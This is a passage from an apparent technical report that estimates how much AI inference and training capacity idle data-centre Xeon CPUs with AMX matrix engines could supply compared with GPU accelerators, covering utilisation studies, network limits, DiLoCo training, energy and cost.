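| Operating accelerators | 65 × 10^21 OP/s | 110 exabytes/s |
| Xeons relative to accelerators | 4.3% | 6.4% |

The bandwidth ratio is 3 to 12 percent across the low and high estimates for the Xeons. LineShine has only 45,360 LX2 chips, but they add 0.18 exabytes per second, or 2.6 percent of the Xeons' total. Servers without matrix engines can use their memory bandwidth for decode almost as well as servers with them, so including AMD's EPYC processors and the large Western Arm fleet would raise the CPUs' share in decode.

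## How much of the installed fleet could do AI work at the same time?

Perhaps a quarter of the installed matrix-engine capacity could do AI work at the same time, if the work consists of many small, independent jobs. That capacity could process prompts about as fast as 180,000 H100s, or 0.7 percent as fast as the world's accelerators combined. A single training run could use far less, because its servers would constantly have to exchange data over ordinary networks.

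### How busy server CPUs are

Nearly every published measurement shows data-centre CPUs idle more than half the time. *Flex* (2020) calculated from a Google cluster's May 2011 records that programs used 43 percent of the CPU capacity on average, although they had requested 110 percent. Google could accept requests for more capacity than it had because few programs use all they request. *Scalable Infrastructure for Workload Characterization of Cluster Traces* (2022) found that CPU use averaged only about 60 percent even on the busiest day in the cluster records it analysed.

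*Borg* (Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues, 2020) studied eight Google clusters with 96,400 machines in May 2019. The median machine's CPU use was 20 to 40 percent higher than in 2011. Even so, high-priority programs, such as those that serve users directly, used only about 30 percent of the CPU capacity set aside for them. Alibaba's servers were idle for longer. *Characterizing Co-located Datacenter Workloads* (2018) found that one Alibaba cluster spent over 80 percent of the time at 10 to 30 percent CPU use.

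Cloud companies divide their servers into virtual machines (VMs), which customers rent as if they were separate computers. *Coach* (Reidys, Zardoshti and colleagues, 2025) covers more than a million VMs on Microsoft's Azure cloud over two weeks in May 2024. Most used less than half of their CPU capacity on average, and the true averages are lower still because the records contain only the highest use in each five-minute interval.

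The newest and lowest figure comes from Cast AI's *Kubernetes optimization report*, which puts average CPU use at 8 percent in 2025, down from 10 percent the year before. The report covers tens of thousands of clusters running Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs among servers. Cast AI sells software that reduces unused CPU capacity, and it measured the clusters before customers turned that software on, so wasteful clusters are probably overrepresented.

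Averages also hide large differences between servers. *The SAP Cloud Infrastructure Dataset* (2025) reports that some servers in SAP's cloud had most of their CPU capacity free for a whole month. On others, the share of time that VMs spent waiting for a processor exceeded 40 percent.

### Why an idle core is not always free

Cloud companies leave some cores unsold so that customers can expand quickly. Other cores are stranded, meaning the server has too little memory or network capacity left to host another VM. Reidys and colleagues found that 8 percent of Azure's CPU capacity was stranded on average. Customers have rented much of the remaining idle capacity and could need it at any moment.

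Cloud companies already sell some of this capacity at a discount. *Towards Cloud Efficiency with Large-scale Workload Characterization* (Parayil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways they do this. A Spot VM uses unsold capacity, and the cloud company can shut it down when a full-price customer arrives. A Harvest VM also grows and shrinks with the spare capacity on its server. Work on a Harvest VM must therefore tolerate interruptions and delays, so it could include summarising an archive of documents overnight but not answering a chatbot's users.

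Two results suggest how much idle capacity a careful owner can recover. Low-priority batch jobs used about 20 percent of the capacity of Google's clusters in 2019. On one Azure cluster, Reidys and colleagues estimated that grouping VMs whose busy hours differ would save about 20 percent of the rented CPU capacity, or 34 percent if the cloud could adjust perfectly every five minutes. But reusing idle cores puts more pressure on memory. In their simulation, the share of time when memory was the resource that kept another VM from fitting rose from 29 to 49 percent.

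AI work can also slow the programs already on a server. A language model writing an answer can use most of a socket's memory bandwidth, even if it runs on only some of the cores. The cores also share power. Stolet, Peter and Kaufmann (2026), in *Idle Cycles Are Not Wasted Cycles*, ran small matrix multiplications on a 96-core AMD EPYC 9655. With every core busy, each did 47 percent as much work as a core running alone. When eight cores were already multiplying matrices on their vector units, giving the idle cores the same work cut the output of the first eight by 37 percent.

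The fleet's peak is calculated from AMX clock speeds that already account for every core being busy, so this loss does not reduce the peak further. The loss affects the server's existing users, and it could be larger on Xeons, where AMX lowers the clock more than vector instructions do.

Power also limits how many servers could do AI work at the same time. Stolet and colleagues note that companies install more servers than they could power at full load. If matrix work added 150 watts to each of the 23 million Xeons with AMX, the fleet would draw another 3.5 gigawatts, and many sites would have to slow their servers down.

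A reasonable central assumption is that AI programs could use 25 percent of the fleet's capacity at once, close to what the Google and Azure results suggest. The low value is 10 percent, for a fleet with little spare power and few customers willing to share. The high value is 50 percent, which would require most servers to be nearly as idle as those in Cast AI's data.

### What AI agents do to idle capacity

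AI agents have raised demand for ordinary CPU work, such as running code and searching the web. TrendForce's *The Great Rebalance* cites a study in which these steps took up to 90.6 percent of the total response time. Training agents by trial and error also takes many CPUs, because the computer has to carry out each action and check the result.

*CPUs are Back* (Wong and Patel, February 2026) reported that leading AI companies were running out of CPUs for this training and competing with cloud providers for x86 servers. At one data centre Microsoft built for OpenAI, a 48-megawatt building of CPUs and storage supports a 295-megawatt GPU cluster. TrendForce expects AI data centres, which now have one CPU for every four to eight GPUs, to move to one for every one or two.

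Arm estimates that data centres for AI agents will need 120 million CPU cores per gigawatt, compared with 30 million in earlier AI data centres. Arm has an interest in a high number, since it now sells server CPUs. If the estimate is right, about 8 gigawatts of these data centres would need as many extra cores as there are in all Xeons with AMX.

Martin (2026), in *Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand*, reports that Intel fell short of demand in the third quarter of 2026 and had signed ten long-term supply agreements by July. James (2026), in *Intel and AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese customers*, describes reports of price rises above 40 percent and of buyers committing to about a year of purchases without a fixed price.

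The shortage probably reduces idle capacity most at the largest cloud companies. An executive at a firm that builds systems for ordinary businesses told Martin that he had not seen such shortages and that his customers were not yet building data centres for agents. Those customers' servers may be as idle as before.

Scarcity can also make companies hold on to capacity they don't need. Cast AI gives this as a reason so many GPUs are idle, and the same could happen with CPUs. Its CPU measurements end in December 2025, so they can't show which effect was stronger in 2026.

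Newer servers are probably busier than average, because cloud companies use them to replace older ones. According to Wong and Patel, one new server replaces ten or more old ones in some cases. Most of the old servers lack AMX, so the servers with matrix engines are probably among the busier ones. An agent's ordinary code doesn't use the matrix engine, but an AI program still needs time on the same core to use that engine.

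### Who owns the processors

A few companies own most accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

Ownership of server CPUs is less concentrated. *Data Center CPU Dominance Is Shifting To AMD And Arm*, an opinion piece in Semiconductor Engineering, estimates that the four largest cloud companies buy about half of all x86 server processors. The estimate is rough and based on 2024 shipments. The rest go to smaller clouds, governments, telecom operators and companies with their own data centres, most of which have no system for renting out spare cores.

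If the four companies also own half of the Xeons with AMX, they have about 2.9 million each. The true number may be lower, since they also buy many AMD chips and design their own Arm chips. If one of them could offer a tenth of its Xeons to a single renter, those 290,000 sockets, running at 20 percent of their peak, could do as much arithmetic as about 9,000 H100s running at 40 percent of theirs.

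The 290,000 sockets would be spread across many regions. Microsoft's internal programs ran in 49 regions when Parayil and colleagues surveyed them, and an even split would put about 5,900 sockets in each. A single customer would rarely get this many. The largest of the 1,034 Microsoft programs in the survey used over 100,000 VMs. If each VM had four cores, the median on Azure, they would fill about 13,000 average Xeons.

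### The network limit on training

The simplest way to train a model on many processors is to give each socket a complete copy of the model and part of each batch of text. Each socket calculates gradients, which determine how each weight should change. The sockets then average their gradients so that every copy changes in the same way.

For a model with 8 billion weights, the gradients take up 16 GB in BF16. A common method first adds them up around a ring of sockets and then sends the totals around the ring, so each socket sends about 32 GB. A network link of 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s) carries 12.5 GB/s:

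*time for one exchange = 32 GB ÷ 12.5 GB/s = 2.6 seconds*

Training takes about 48 billion operations per token for this model. A socket sustaining 34 TFLOP/s, which is 30 percent of the 56-core Xeon's peak, can process about 1,800 tokens during one exchange. A batch of 4 million tokens therefore provides enough work for about 2,200 sockets:

*4,000,000 tokens ÷ 1,800 tokens per socket = about 2,200 sockets*

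With more sockets, each would finish its share of the batch sooner and then wait for the network. The 2,200 sockets together sustain 75,000 TFLOP/s, the same as 190 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak. They would take a little over a week to train the model on a trillion tokens.

Slower sockets do not change this total. Average Xeons at 10 percent of their peak would each sustain 6 TFLOP/s, so it would take about 12,300 of them to do the same work. The size of the model makes no difference either, because both the arithmetic and the gradients grow in proportion to it:

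*highest sustained rate = 1.5 × tokens per batch × network bytes per second per socket*

The rate would fall to a quarter with 25 Gb/s links. It would also fall if two sockets shared one link, as they often do in a two-socket server.

Larger batches raise the limit, but beyond a certain size the model learns less from each token. Dividing the model's layers among several sockets would also help, because each socket would exchange gradients only for its own layers. But 1,800 tokens is shorter than many training texts, so each group of sockets would process only one short text at a time, and most of the sockets would be idle while others processed their layers.

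GPU clusters avoid much of the problem because fast links within each server or rack let several GPUs share one copy of a model efficiently.

### Training with less communication

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, lets groups of processors exchange data much less often:

1. Each group starts with the same weights and trains on its own data for a set number of steps, often a hundred or more.
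2. It calculates how much its weights have changed.
3. The groups average their changes.
4. They update the shared weights with this average, carrying over part of the previous changes as momentum, and start the next round.

A group that communicates every 100 steps sends the others about a hundredth as much data as one that communicates every step. According to *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), researchers have trained models of up to 10 billion weights with up to 500 times less communication. DiLoCo, one such method, matched the prediction accuracy of ordinary training when it used up to eight copies of the model, but researchers have studied performance on practical tasks less.

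Very infrequent exchanges can reduce quality. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compares perplexity, a measure of prediction error in which lower is better:

| Method | Two machines | Four machines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 34.13 | 34.12 |
| DiLoCo, exchange every 128 steps | 35.35 | 33.33 |
| DiLoCo, exchange every 512 steps | 36.37 | 35.99 |

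Newer versions also cope better with slow or failed machines. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies of the model differ slightly, so training does not depend on a perfect exchange among them. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Google researchers let each group continue without waiting for the others. They simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year. With 16 groups, the chips spent 86 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 40 percent with a single group. Models trained this way performed about as well as ones from ordinary training, but the physical experiments used only thousands of chips.

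DiLoCo reduces traffic between groups of servers, so a renter could combine servers in distant regions, but the CPU sockets within each group would still have to exchange gradients at every step. If 16 groups divided the same batch of 4 million tokens, each could keep only a sixteenth as many sockets busy as a single group processing the whole batch, so the total number of busy sockets would stay the same.

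The total rises only if each group gets its own large batch. Sixteen groups with 4 million tokens each could use 35,000 fast sockets, equal to about 3,000 H100s at 40 percent of their peak. The combined batch would be 64 million tokens, which may be too large to train an 8-billion-weight model efficiently. Treating every socket as a separate group would avoid the exchanges at each step but would require thousands of groups, far more than the eight or 16 in these results.

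### Why independent inference jobs escape this limit

Running a trained model, or inference, needs very little communication if the model fits on one server. The server loads the weights once. For an 8-billion-weight model in INT8, this takes less than a second over a 100 Gb/s link. After that, the server just receives prompts and returns answers, and a 1,000-token prompt is a few kilobytes of text. Thousands of servers can process separate documents without communicating with each other. They can be in different clouds, and if one shuts down, another can repeat its job.

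Models that need several servers depend on the network between them, because the servers must exchange intermediate results for every token. The estimate for scattered inference therefore applies mainly to small and medium-sized models.

### Energy and cost

At peak, a Xeon with AMX performs about a quarter as many BF16 operations per watt as an H100:

| Chip | BF16 peak | Power limit | Peak per watt |
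|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon 8480+, 56 cores | 115 TFLOP/s | 350 W | 0.33 TFLOP/s |
| Granite Rapids, 128 cores | 262 TFLOP/s | 500 W | 0.52 TFLOP/s |
| H100 | 989 TFLOP/s | 700 W | 1.4 TFLOP/s |
| Blackwell GPU in a rack system | about 2,470 TFLOP/s | 1,200 W | 2.1 TFLOP/s |

If the Xeon 8480+ sustains 20 percent of its peak and the GPUs sustain 40 percent, the Xeon uses about nine times as much energy per operation as an H100 and 12 to 13 times as much as the Blackwell GPU. Wong and Patel say CPUs are 100 to 1,000 times worse than GPUs in performance and efficiency, but they compare the numbers of vector units, so their range is much too pessimistic for a Xeon that uses AMX.

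Rental prices vary by region and contract, so this comparison uses round numbers. Cast AI puts the cost of an idle CPU core at cents per hour and that of an idle GPU at dollars per hour. If a core costs 5 cents an hour and an H100 costs $3, an average 30-core Xeon costs $1.50 an hour. The Xeon sustains 12 TFLOP/s when reading prompts, and the H100 sustains about 400. Each sustained TFLOP/s therefore costs 12 cents an hour on the Xeon and 0.8 cents on the H100, a 16-fold difference.

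Spot prices narrow the cost gap between the Xeon and the H100. At 1 cent per core, the Xeon would cost about three times as much as the H100 for reading prompts and about the same for writing answers, where memory bandwidth sets the speed. A Spot price would lower the H100's cost too, but Cast AI found that only about 2 percent of GPUs ran on Spot.

Idle matrix engines are worth most to companies that already own them, because those companies pay only for the extra electricity. If AMX work raises an 8480+ from 120 to 350 watts and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, one sustained TFLOP/s costs about 0.1 cents an hour. The same throughput costs more on a rented H100, even though the Xeon is much less efficient. A company that has to rent its hardware would usually do better with a GPU.

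### The reduced totals

For scattered inference, the paper total shrinks twice. AI programs sustain about 20 percent of the peak when reading prompts, and they could use about 25 percent of the fleet at once:

*CPUs: 1.41 × 10^21 FLOP/s × 20% × 25% = 0.07 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 180,000 H100s at 40 percent of their peak*

Accelerator capacity must be discounted too. The 40 percent rate is within the 35 to 50 percent range that *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes as healthy for training. But NVIDIA's internal clusters averaged only about 20 percent over two weeks, so 40 percent may be too high.

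Many accelerators are also idle. *DeepShare* (2026) cites production studies that put overall GPU use at 25 to 52 percent, and Cast AI measured 5 percent in its customers' clusters. Some of the unused capacity is unavailable. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) cites a study which found that Alibaba's idle GPUs are scattered across machines, lack matching CPUs or are reserved. In *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, Meiyi Li (2026) found that Alibaba had allocated nearly all of its 155,410 GPUs even though their reported use was low.

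Time that accelerators already spend on AI counts towards their AI capacity, whereas most of the work CPUs already do is not AI. If accelerators are busy half the time and AI programs could use half of their idle time, 75 percent of the stock is available for AI, or about 25 million of the 33 million H100-equivalents in operation.

The same shares apply to the memory bandwidth used for writing answers. A quarter of the Xeons' 7.1 exabytes per second equals the bandwidth of about 530,000 H100s.

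For one large training run, the installed fleet should be compared with one large GPU cluster. If the 295-megawatt cluster contains Blackwell GPUs and each needs 2 kilowatts, including networking and cooling, it has about 370,000 H100-equivalents. The simulations for Decoupled DiLoCo suggest that under ordinary training, a cluster of this size would do useful work only 88 percent of the time because of failures, which reduces its effective capacity to about 325,000 H100-equivalents.

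| Type of work | CPUs | Accelerators | CPUs relative to accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts, scattered jobs | 180,000 (50,000 to 450,000) | 25 million | 0.7% (0.2 to 2%) |
| Writing answers, scattered jobs | 530,000 (160,000 to 1.3 million) | 25 million | 2% (0.6 to 6%) |
| One large training run | 190 (50 to 3,000) | 325,000 | 0.06% (0.01 to 0.9%) |

Capacity is measured in H100s running at 40 percent of their peak, except for writing answers, where it is measured in H100s' worth of memory bandwidth. The ranges for scattered jobs assume independent input errors, and the percentages also allow for a 1.5-fold error in the accelerator figures. For training, the low value assumes 25 Gb/s links, and the high value assumes 16 DiLoCo groups with full-sized batches.

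The result for scattered jobs depends on whether the accelerators' current AI work counts. For someone looking to run additional work, only spare capacity matters, and on that basis the CPUs' share for reading prompts rises from 0.7 to 2.2 percent. The share rises because, on the same assumptions, a quarter of the accelerators' capacity is idle and available, the same fraction as for CPUs, so the discounts for availability cancel out.

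Doubling the number of Xeons in service would double the capacity for scattered jobs, but the training run could not use the extra chips without faster links, larger batches or a training method that needs less communication within each group.
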